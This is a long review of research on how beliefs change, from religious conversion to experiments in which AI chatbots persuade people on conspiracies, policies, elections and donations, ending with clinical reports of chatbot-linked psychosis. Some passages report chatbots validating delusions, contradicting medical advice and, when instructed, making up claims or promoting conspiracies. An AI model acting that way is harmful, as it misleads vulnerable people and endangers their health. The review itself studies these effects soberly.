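These results suggest that the average convert changes much less than church testimonies imply. But the average may understate the change in real converts. Some people are unsure what "born-again" means and may answer differently from one interview to the next without having changed. If half of the apparent converts were like this and their attendance did not change, the increase among real converts would be 14% instead of 7%. Burge also notes that some people may have started going to church before they adopted the label, and that the surveys leave out conversions in childhood and adolescence, which are probably the majority.

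Some people do seem to undergo large, lasting changes. The psychologists William Miller and Janet C'de Baca coined the term "quantum change" for a sudden, vivid and lasting transformation, and interviewed 55 people who said they had experienced one. Some described a mystical experience and others a sudden insight. They had volunteered after reading a newspaper article about the research, so their accounts describe what the most striking cases are like but do not show how common they are. Smith found that people in a representative sample gave briefer and plainer accounts than the volunteers in much of the literature on conversion.

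Zinnbauer and Pargament describe an older study of 17 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. The study found that after their conversion, all but one had stopped using drugs and alcohol, and nearly half had changed their career plans to a helping profession. Most media experiments could not have measured changes this broad. But the study had no comparison group, so we can't know how many of the students would have stopped anyway.

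### Crisis and personal ties

Converts often say they had personal troubles beforehand. Zinnbauer and Pargament cite research in which 80% of converts reported serious distress, such as despair or doubts about their own worth, in the two years before their conversion. In Smith's survey, 47% of those who had changed mentioned a personal problem, most often an illness, accident or death. Half mentioned a religious activity, usually an ordinary one such as attending a service, and many mentioned both.

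A crisis might make someone more open to change by showing that their old outlook no longer works, but illness and bereavement are common, and most people who go through them do not convert. In the study of Christian students, the converts did not report significantly more stressful events than the students who had not changed. But the converts and the students who had become more religious without a conversion both remembered feeling more stressed, scoring 32 and 31 on a standard scale, against 27 for the students who had not changed. Similar events may have affected them more, or people who feel that religion has improved their lives may remember the time before it as worse than it was.

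Personal ties may matter as much as distress. In a 1965 study of an obscure religious group in California, the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark argued that people converted when they formed close friendships with members and had few ties outside the group to hold them back. A later study of new Mormons also described a gradual process that depended on social circumstances. According to Zinnbauer and Pargament, such models have had limited success in predicting who will convert. Joining a church also does not necessarily mean a change of outlook. Smith notes that Americans often change denomination because they have married, divorced or moved.

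Friends, unlike a film, can repeat the message every week, answer objections, and make it harder to go back. The Fox News viewers whom Broockman and Kalla paid to watch CNN had nobody to keep them watching when the money stopped, and most returned to Fox. A convert who has joined a congregation or a political party has new friends who would be disappointed if the convert left. This could produce something like the hysteresis of the cusp model, even if nothing in the convert's own mind works that way.

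The novelist Arthur Koestler gave one of the best-known accounts of a political conversion in *The God That Failed* (1949), a collection of essays by former communists. He described reading Marx, Engels and Lenin in Berlin and feeling that the whole universe suddenly made sense. But he thought he had been ready to convert because German society was falling apart during the economic collapse. He joined the Communist Party at the end of 1931 and left it in 1938, after years of growing doubt. Even when books seem to have had a powerful effect, it is hard to know how they would have affected the same reader in a more prosperous decade.

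### Why life-changing books are hard to study

The book-club members who named *Atlas Shrugged* or the Bible as an influence on their lives may have been right, but their testimony is weak evidence. It leaves out everyone who read the same books and did not change, and it includes no comparison with similar people who never read those books.

The missing comparison matters more when a book has many readers. Suppose a million people read a novel, and one in 500 would have had a major change of outlook in the following year anyway. Then 2,000 readers could truthfully say that their outlook changed after reading it, even if the novel had no effect. Many would sincerely credit the novel, especially if its theme resembled the change.

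Readers also choose their books. Someone who is losing interest in socialism is more likely to pick up *Atlas Shrugged*, and may have borrowed it from a friend who was already arguing with him about taxes. The book might then speed up the change, give him words for it, or have no effect and only mark when it happened. In Smith's survey, only 2% of the people who had changed mentioned secular study as a cause. However, the interviewers did not ask specifically about books, and some of the religious activities probably involved reading.

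Memory makes these possibilities even harder to separate. The students in Wolfe and Williams's experiment forgot how much a text on spanking had changed their views, so people may overlook books that influenced them. Converts may make the opposite mistake, crediting a single afternoon with a novel for a change that took years of doubt, conversation and rereading. Many religious and political groups encourage this by having members tell a story with a clear before and after. Accounts of people who formed delusions while talking to chatbots are also hard to interpret, because the person may already have been unwell.

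Experiments cannot rule out rare conversions. If a novel converts one reader in 1,000, an experiment with 500 readers has a 61% chance of including no converts (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). Even if each convert moved by 100 points, the average would rise by 0.1 points. Yet the novel would convert 1,000 people in a readership of a million. Better evidence would come from diaries or letters that readers wrote before and after reading the book, or from a survey that had already interviewed them several times.

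### Whether adults' views stay settled

Long-running surveys that interview the same people repeatedly can show how often adults' views change permanently. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used three interviews with each person to compare two theories. One is that adults actively update their views in response to new information. The other is that people form settled dispositions early in life, and their later answers vary around these dispositions without changing them.

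Suppose a man rates his support for a policy at 40 in the first interview and 60 in the second. If he has changed his mind, his third answer should be close to 60. If his settled view is around 50 and his answers vary with his mood or the day's news, the third should be close to 50. Two interviews are not enough to tell which is true, because either could produce the move from 40 to 60.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, the large American survey that Smith also used. The results were complicated, but fit the theory of settled dispositions somewhat better. Most changes did not seem to last, and lasting ones were somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile public issues. Kiley and Vaisey later applied a refined version of the test to more than 500 questions and found stronger evidence that most answers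 reflect dispositions formed before adulthood.

The American interviews covered only four years. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) reports that studies with longer records have found lasting changes in attitudes and values after major life transitions. Lersch used six long-running surveys to test a model that allows for both early influences and later adaptation. Both sets of findings can be true if most people's views are stable most of the time but can change when their circumstances change. That would also fit what converts say about crises and new friends.

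Settled dispositions would help explain why the effects of most films and broadcasts fade. Like the day's news, a film may change someone's answer for a while without changing their underlying view, so the answer later returns to it. However, these surveys don't detect converts well. If 3% of adults changed their views lastingly over four years while the other 97% stayed as they were, the overall pattern would still look like settled dispositions.

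### How belief moves within a conversation

The same question about averages and individuals arises when opinions change within minutes. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, built PersuasionTrace, a system that asks people for their opinion after every message in a conversation with an AI persuader, instead of only at the beginning and end. In the standard version, a participant rates agreement with a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5 then argues for the other side in four messages, and the participant rates the statement again after each.

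An algorithm sorted 84 of these records into two groups. The 44 people in one group hardly moved, ending an average of 4 points closer to the AI's side. The 40 in the other moved a long way early in the conversation, then drifted partly back, ending an average of 44 points closer. The average across all 84 people, about 23 points, describes neither group well.

The evidence for two distinct kinds of people is weak, although this looks like the pattern that the cusp model predicts, with some people holding firm and others jumping. The algorithm, k-means, divides any data into as many groups as the researcher requests. Even if people's changes were spread evenly between 0 and 50 points, it would produce two groups, with averages of about 12 and 38. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the groups mainly reflect how far people moved overall, and they call their findings provisional. The partial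 drift back also differs from the simplest version of the cusp, in which someone who has jumped stays near the new position.

Asking for an opinion after every message may affect the result. People might stick to their earlier answers to seem consistent, or think harder about the topic than they otherwise would. *Unfreezing attitudes*, a conference abstract on the network version of the cusp, points out that if attention makes opinions harder to change, a persuader should supply information without drawing more attention to the issue. Repeated questions draw attention to the issue, so they could make opinions harder to change.

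A move of 44 points in under ten minutes is large and fast, but participants rated only one statement, which for many of them probably had little to do with their politics or identity, and nobody asked them again weeks later. People in another group each discussed a personal decision, such as whether to leave a job. They also moved more than a control group that had talked about something unrelated, though that control group seems to have had only nine people.

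Moore and colleagues also found that people in the group that moved further had received more emotional messages, while messages that relied on authority were associated with less persuasion. However, the researchers did not assign these styles at random, and GPT-5 may have changed its approach in response to what people wrote.

They then used the records to test simulated listeners, which other researchers often use in place of people because they are cheap. An ordinary language model acting as a listener was a poor substitute. In one case, its position on whether governments should be allowed to censor the internet moved by 89 points when the persuader only repeated that the proposition was false, and by less than 1 point when GPT-5 argued the same case. A simulator that tracked several connected beliefs and updated them after each message was less easily swayed by repetition. The AI persuaders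 also ranked in a different order with this simulator, so a company that trained a persuader on simulated listeners could end up with one that is good at persuading language models but not people.

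## Experiments with AI persuaders

Unlike a film, a chatbot can respond to each person's objections. Since 2024, researchers have tested how persuasive these conversations are in randomised experiments with about 100,000 people. In most of the experiments, paid volunteers rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat for several minutes with an AI instructed to argue one side, and then rate the statement again. The control group usually chats with an AI about something unrelated, so the fairest comparison is with films tested against no message or an unrelated one. Those films moved people by about 6 points on average.

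### Conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, drew wide attention to persuasion by AI. More than 2,000 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of messages. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. A 20% fall takes someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, so many participants probably still leaned towards their theory.

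Most of these theories were old, and plenty of material debunking them was already online. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes a harder test with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about two recent events, the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The researchers ran each experiment soon after the event, when even investigators knew little. The chatbot could still counter the theories, partly by questioning people's reasoning and admitting when nobody yet knew the answer.

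*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) found that the technique also works in the other direction.

### What makes an AI more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which tested what features of an AI system affect how persuasive it is. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models argued for 707 positions, balanced between left and right, on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and defence. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still receive their full fee, but on average they completed seven.

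Conversation was more persuasive than a written message. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points, while a 200-word message written by the same model moved readers by 6.1 points, about as much as the average film or drama in Rahmani and colleagues' meta-analysis.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues then compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain (points) |
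|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the main training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model (open models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence instead of simply to persuade | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size but differed in post-training, the further training a developer gives a model to shape its behaviour. The 3.5-point gain shows that post-training can matter a great deal, but OpenAI had not published what it changed, so it is unclear which part of the post-training produced the gain.

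The reward model shows more clearly how someone could deliberately train a persuader. The researchers trained this second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a given reply would move the listener. At each turn, the persuader produced at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. A political group with little money could therefore build a persuader about as good as a leading commercial model of the previous year. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no significant effect.

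The researchers tried three ways of tailoring arguments to each participant, including training models on participants' ages, party loyalties and reasons for their opinions. None increased persuasion by more than a point, although many people worry that AI will tailor arguments to each voter's personality and politics. Tailoring can help only if different people respond to different arguments, so the small gain suggests that people mostly respond to the same ones, as Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found with political advertisements.

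The researchers also randomly assigned the models one of eight sets of instructions. One set told the model to tell stories, and another to practise "deep canvassing", in which a canvasser asks about people's own experiences and listens without judging. Instructions to provide facts and evidence worked best. Instructions for deep canvassing did worse than simply asking the model to be as persuasive as possible. This is evidence against the idea that stories are the best way to change political attitudes, but it only covers stories that these models could tell in a short chat with a stranger, which are a poor substitute for a two-hour film.

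### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had an AI system with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, and professional fact-checkers validated a sample of its ratings. The system rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the later version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments, the figures were 56% and 70%.

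The models do not seem to have persuaded people by making false claims. In one test, a model that the researchers told to make information up made slightly more false claims than it did under its usual instructions to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. Across all the conversations, the total number of claims predicted persuasion, and the number of false claims did not improve the prediction. Models may make false claims because they run out of well-supported facts when they have to supply 25 in ten minutes. If so, a developer could in principle make a model more accurate without making it much less persuasive.

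A system that combined the best model, instructions, training and personal information would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. These are statistical estimates from the conditions tested, which included models only up to May 2025.

### Voters in three countries

People may have hardly thought about a policy such as a new tax on flights, but most voters have a settled opinion of the candidates in a national election. Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could change those opinions in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), a set of four experiments with about 6,500 people. Participants exchanged three to five rounds of messages with an AI that argued for a particular candidate or position.

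According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), conversations with AI before the 2024 American presidential election moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the AI moved opponents of the candidate it argued for by up to 10 points. Even the American effect is several times that of an average advertisement in the 2016 campaign, which was about 1 point. But a conversation takes much longer than an advertisement and demands more attention, and the figure for advertisements is an average over all viewers, not just the candidate's opponents.

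The smaller effect in the United States fits the earlier evidence from campaigns. American voters had heard about Trump for nearly a decade, so they had less to learn from a chatbot than they would have about a less familiar candidate.

Facts mattered here too, as the AI was far less persuasive when Lin and colleagues told it not to use any. Most of the claims they checked were accurate, but models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates. Rand, a senior author of this paper and the one on 707 issues, told Vanguard's news agency that the models were probably reproducing patterns in their training data.

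Some experiments have found almost no persuasion. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people either read fixed statements or debated a controversial topic with a language model, and their opinions hardly changed. The model's stated position shifted considerably during the debates. A persuader that backs away from its position is unlikely to change many minds, so the result may be due more to a badly designed persuader than to human stubbornness. The experiment was also small, with fewer than 90 people in each of its three groups.

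### AI against skilled human persuaders

Early comparisons suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 that found no average difference. The results varied widely with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. Most human persuaders in such studies were ordinary people doing online jobs, who may have had little skill or motivation.

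In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against much stronger human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations. In the first three, each person discussed one of ten British policies with an AI or a human persuader. The software matched them at random without revealing whether the persuader was an AI or a human. The AI systems included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, all instructed to base their arguments on information.

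The weakest human group was 132 members of the public. The next was the top tenth of 1,154 competitors in a four-round persuasion tournament. The third was 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The last was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation.

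| Persuader | Effect against an unrelated chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points, or half a standard deviation if answers have an SD of 25. That is roughly twice the average effect of films and dramas. The confidence intervals for the AI's lead over each group are well above zero, and it led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

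Some of the ten questions were as much moral as political, such as whether to legalise assisted suicide or return historic objects Britain took from other countries. The advantage therefore seems to extend to ethical disputes, at least those about a specific policy. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026), by Landes, Francis and Everett, suggests in its title that people give AI some authority on moral questions but keep their own judgement.

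Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately, which could reveal exceptional people hidden by the average. The best reached 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI in the same experiments. They adjusted each estimate towards the group average, because 20 or so conversations are too few to measure one person's skill well. But even without this adjustment, only three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. Chance alone would have produced about 16 if the humans had all been as persuasive as the AI.

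The statistical model detected no variation in skill among the debaters, although some were world champions and others had only reached a semi-final. Everyone at that level may argue equally well, or the format may have given the better debaters little chance to stand out.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

The next experiment tested whether coaching could close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and used more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which was not statistically significant. The AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

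The AI lost its lead when it had to write replies about as short and slow as the debaters' own. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The researchers therefore made some of the AI systems write about 51 words at a time and wait about 92 seconds before replying. This version and the coached debaters differed by 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

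So the AI was better than elite debaters mainly because it could write much more in the time available. Any campaign that used AI would have the same advantage, but its size probably depends on the medium. Someone speaking at an ordinary 150 words a minute says about 240 words in 95 seconds, more than four times what the debaters typed. In a spoken conversation, an AI that spoke 294 words a turn would be tedious and perhaps less persuasive.

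The human persuaders also lacked some of their usual strengths in these experiments. They could not paste in prepared paragraphs, type while they waited for a reply, or meet the person they were talking to, although the canvassers were used to talking to people on doorsteps and streets. Everyone was arguing with strangers, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that AI might not beat persuaders whom people already know and trust.

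*Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper *Vek*, describes an experiment in which an AI phoned about 4,300 Americans and tried to change their political views. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive, while the topic and the person called made more difference.

### Do more facts make an AI more persuasive?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI had no significant advantage over people.

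The earlier experiments on 707 issues had similar results. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and the instructions that produced the most claims were also the most persuasive. A logarithmic scale implies diminishing returns, so going from 5 claims to 10 has the same effect as going from 20 to 40. This would limit how much a future system could gain by adding more facts.

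The comparison between the coached debaters and the slowed AI fits the theory less well. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to about 4.6. The slowed AI made 12 claims, about 2.6 times as many, yet it was no more persuasive. If only the number of claims mattered, the slowed AI should have been ahead by about 1.8 points, which is slightly outside the confidence interval. (Going from the debaters' 3 claims to the AI's 37 multiplies them by about 12 and adds 4.6 points, so multiplying them by 2.6 should add about 1.8.) Each of the debaters' claims may have been more persuasive, perhaps because they chose more relevant facts.

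Slowing and shortening the AI's replies changed more than the number of claims. It also made the AI seem more human, and it made people feel less understood and enjoy the conversation less, though their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly twice as much.

Seeming human might itself have made the AI less persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw no point in arguing with something whose position they assumed was fixed.

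An instant 294-word reply strongly suggests that the writer is a machine, even if nobody says so. Part of the unrestricted AI's lead might therefore have come from people not bothering to argue with a machine. This resembles the theory that stories persuade by reducing counter-arguing, except that Tomaino's participants noticed the argument and chose not to dispute it. Morning exercise is a low-stakes topic, however, and people may argue harder about immigration, whether with a person or an AI.

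The simplest way to separate these explanations would be to give people AI messages of the same length and speed that contain 5, 15 or 40 claims. No one has done this yet. Claim density is the best available explanation of the AI's lead, and several kinds of comparison support it well, but it has not been decisively tested.

### Donations to charity

Attitudes are easier to change than behavior, as the documentaries about meat showed, so the fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured donations. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. The participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

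People who had talked to the AI gave on average 17.2p more than a control group that had chatted about something non-political, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.4p more. The AI's effect was about three times the canvassers', but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could have been anywhere from nothing to nearly 13p. The 10.8p difference between the two effects is more reliable, with a confidence interval from 6.4p to 15.1p. The AI persuaded more people to give and obtained larger gifts from those who did.

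The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve. Afterwards, people rated their partner on seven things that might encourage giving, such as emotional appeal, making a concrete plan to donate, and information about results. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, including the six it had no instructions to use. It may have been good at all of them, but people who enjoy a conversation tend to rate every aspect of it highly, so these ratings are a poor guide to why people gave.

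An AI conversation may not be much better at persuading people to donate than a good page of writing. In the contest described earlier, readers of the winning argument by Singer and Lindauer gave about 14% more of a possible $10 bonus than the control group did. The AI's effect was 17% of a £1 bonus, after a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes. The two experiments differ in the charity, the country and the amount at stake, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the AI did better than the canvassers partly because it is hard for people to raise money by typing.

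A pound is also very little money. Other research has found that an AI's effects on people's attitudes can be unrelated to its effects on their political action, and that conversations full of facts are not especially effective at getting people to act. An AI that changes people's views on immigration will not necessarily get them to vote, march or donate every month.

### How much lasts

In September 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked all participants to answer the questions again. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversations to 1.9 points after a median of 10 months, about 15% of the original effect.

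The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable, probably only because it was smaller than the AI's to begin with. If the humans' effects had faded at the same rate as the AI's, they would have shrunk from between 4.7 and 9.7 points to between 0.7 and 1.4, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. We therefore can't conclude that AI changes minds more durably than people do.

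The AI also had no detectable effect on donations about four and a half months later, when people received a new £1 bonus and decided again how much to give. Perhaps it had persuaded them to make one gift without changing how generous they were.

In the experiments on 707 issues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after one month. Vanguard reports that about a third remained among American voters.

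Together, these figures suggest that most of the fading happens early. If an effect lost 60% of its size every month, 12.9 points would shrink to almost nothing in 10 months, but 1.9 points remained, which implies that the decline slowed. This conclusion is tentative because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments with different models. It would fit the evidence that most adults have settled dispositions.

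By this measure, the effects of AI persuasion are no more durable than those of a good drama. About 27% of the effect of *Tamapendo*, the Tanzanian radio drama about forced marriage, remained after 15 months. However, the ten-month estimate for AI comes from an unplanned follow-up, and people who agree to answer questions after so long may not be typical.

The conspiracy experiment is the exception, since its effect had not shrunk after two months. One possible reason is that an opinion about immigration or the monarchy depends on many considerations, and people keep encountering more of them in the news. Someone who believes in a conspiracy because of a few pieces of evidence may not come across new evidence for it after learning that those pieces are false. This explanation is untested, and nobody has shown that the effect would last 10 months.

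These experiments all involved only one conversation, or one per issue. People who talk to the same AI every day might hear the same view again before the effect has faded, like regular viewers of a partisan channel. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues name this as a question for future research.

### When nearly half of opponents change sides

In the contest with human experts, 48% of people who opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. This could have happened without the large changes of opinion that the figure suggests.

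The figure counts everyone who crossed the midpoint, so the size of the shift behind it depends on where opponents started. Suppose their first answers are spread evenly between 0 and 50, and the AI moves each of them 24 points. The 48% who start above 26 cross the midpoint and count as having changed sides, while the rest move just as far but still object. If half of the opponents instead start between 40 and 50, a shift of less than 10 points is enough to produce the same figure.

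A 24-point shift would not be surprising. In the experiments on 707 issues, the average effect on people who started out disagreeing was 15.2 points, and the estimate for the most persuasive combination was 26.1. A moderate shift in everyone would therefore produce about the 48% figure, which is no evidence that a large minority completely changed their minds.

Some people would also have crossed the midpoint without any persuasion. People rarely give exactly the same rating twice in half an hour, so those who start near 50 can end up on the other side by chance. If opponents' starting ratings were evenly spread and the changes between the control group's two ratings had an SD of 10, about 8% of opponents would change sides after chatting about something unrelated.

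The shares were lower in other experiments, though these measured different things. Tech Policy Press describes one in which 29% of participants moved from an inaccurate belief to a more accurate one after a conversation with ChatGPT. In the election experiments, about one in ten people in Canada and Poland changed which candidate they intended to vote for, compared with about one in 25 in the United States. This order fits the earlier evidence that opinions are harder to reverse when they are closely tied to other opinions.

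None of these results shows a conversion. In each study, the researchers asked about only one policy, belief or vote, so they could not have detected a wider change. The ten-month follow-up also implies that most people who changed sides on a policy later moved back, or at least ended up close to where they began.

But the small average that remained could still include a few large and lasting changes. If all of the 1.9 points came from people who moved by 50 points and stayed there, they would be about 4% of participants. Lasting reversals at that rate would matter a great deal if millions of people had such conversations.

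### Stories that people write with AI

Almost all of these systems used arguments to persuade people. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested one that instead helps people write a story about their own lives. Participants first answer questions about their circumstances. The system writes an opening in which an event affects them, predicts the consequences for someone in their position, and works these into a plot. The participant then continues the story, and whenever they pause, the system suggests a few words they can accept or ignore.

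The first experiment had 1,007 American participants. One group spent about six minutes using the system to write about having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to the grants that fund specialists' training. Another read a professionally written story about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment. A third used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, used the same design but was about a cyberattack on satellites.

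The researchers measured how close the problem felt to participants' own lives and whether participants supported policies to deal with it. The table shows how much higher the people who had written about the problem scored on these measures, in standard deviations.

| | Against the professional story | Against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
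| Satellite security: closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security: policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The system made both problems feel closer by almost the same amount, but policy attitudes changed much only on satellites (0.67 SD, compared with 0.10 SD on science funding). Rahmani and colleagues provide the nearest equivalent for ordinary stories, an average effect of 0.24 SD for films and dramas compared with no message or an unrelated one. The personal stories were less than half as effective as that on science funding and nearly three times as effective on satellites. Two topics are too few to show whether such stories are generally more effective than ordinary ones.

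Subtracting one column from the other gives the effect of the professional stories relative to unrelated writing. On science funding, the result is −0.06 SD, so the story about the girl with cancer had essentially no effect. On satellites, it is 0.13 SD, somewhat below the average for films and dramas. Part of the system's advantage over a "conventional" story is therefore due to the weakness of the stories it was compared with. In the science experiment, the two stories also differed in their argument, since one was about a cure and the other about a shortage of specialists.

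Familiarity probably explains some of the difference between the topics. On science funding, people who said they knew little about it became more supportive, by 0.21 SD compared with unrelated writing and 0.32 SD compared with the professional story, while the attitudes of the rest hardly changed. Few people have a firm view on the security of satellites, so their attitudes are easier to change. But some of the difference may come from better measurement, because Ashkinaze and colleagues replaced the two attitude questions in the first experiment with seven more sensitive ones in the second.

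The experiments did not include a group that wrote the same kind of story without AI, so they did not measure how much the AI's suggestions changed attitudes. People are good at persuading themselves, and spending six minutes imagining a disaster might change attitudes with or without AI. The AI mostly supplied concrete details for the stories, while participants supplied the feelings and the point of view. The details may have helped, and three quarters of participants said the suggestions did.

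Personal information seems to have been more useful here than in political argument, where it added less than half a point. A chatbot that knows a man's age and party can only guess which argument he will like, whereas a story about his own commute or doctor shows him a consequence he may never have connected with himself.

Absorption in the story played little part in the system's effect on attitudes, except when it came with a feeling that the problem was close to home. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not randomise either feeling, so this is only suggestive, but Oschatz and Marker likewise found that absorption accounted for very little of the advantage of ordinary stories. If that feeling of closeness matters more than absorption, an AI would need to know enough about someone's life to change their mind, but would not need to write as well as a good novelist.

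## Reports from everyday chatbot use

In most experiments with AI persuaders, a paid volunteer talks to an unfamiliar chatbot for about ten minutes. Outside experiments, some people talk to the same chatbot for months, tell it about their grief or their marriage, and come to trust it. If AI can cause large changes in outlook that short experiments would miss, these people are the most likely to show them.

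The best-documented cases of belief change involve delusions, which are false beliefs that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against them. Most people never develop one, so these cases are a poor guide to how chatbots affect ordinary political and moral opinions. But in some of them, the person's outlook changed as broadly as it would in a religious conversion.

### Clinical cases

*"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old Californian woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions). A Romanian report on the case, Antena 3's *O tânără, cadru medical, a ajuns la psihiatrie*, adds that she worked in healthcare and was badly short of sleep after a 36-hour shift when she asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether her brother,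 a software engineer, might have left a digital trace of himself. During another sleepless night, she asked it to help her talk to him again. The chatbot first replied that it could not replace him, but later in the conversation it mentioned tools for "digital resurrection" and assured her she was not crazy.

Her doctors obtained the chat logs, and Pierre says the idea first appeared that night. This makes the case unusually good evidence that a chatbot can help start a delusion. But she was also grieving and taking prescribed stimulants, and both stimulants and lack of sleep can contribute to psychosis without any chatbot.

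In other cases the illness clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media contained coded messages for him. Doctors had already diagnosed him with psychosis when he began spending most evenings with an AI chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose mania was caused by drugs. The chatbot seemed to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice, which could be dangerous in itself.

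Doctors tend to publish striking cases, and a single case cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that case reports can suggest explanations but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

### How many patients

Hospital records give a better idea of how common these cases are. In *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for terms such as "ChatGPT". According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), 215,712 people received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers linked psychosis to chatbot use in 28 of them, or about 1 in 7,700. They also classified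 the chatbot's role in each case, and Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026) lists the number of cases for each role.

| Role of the chatbot | Meaning | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Strengthened ideas that were already distorted | 18 |
| Object | Was what the delusion was about | 6 |
| Catalyst | Set off symptoms in someone previously well | 3 |
| Co-author | Helped to build the delusional story | 1 |

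The total is probably too low, because a chatbot appears in a record only if the patient or clinician brought it up and the clinician wrote it down. The roles are also uncertain, since nobody has clinically validated the rating system.

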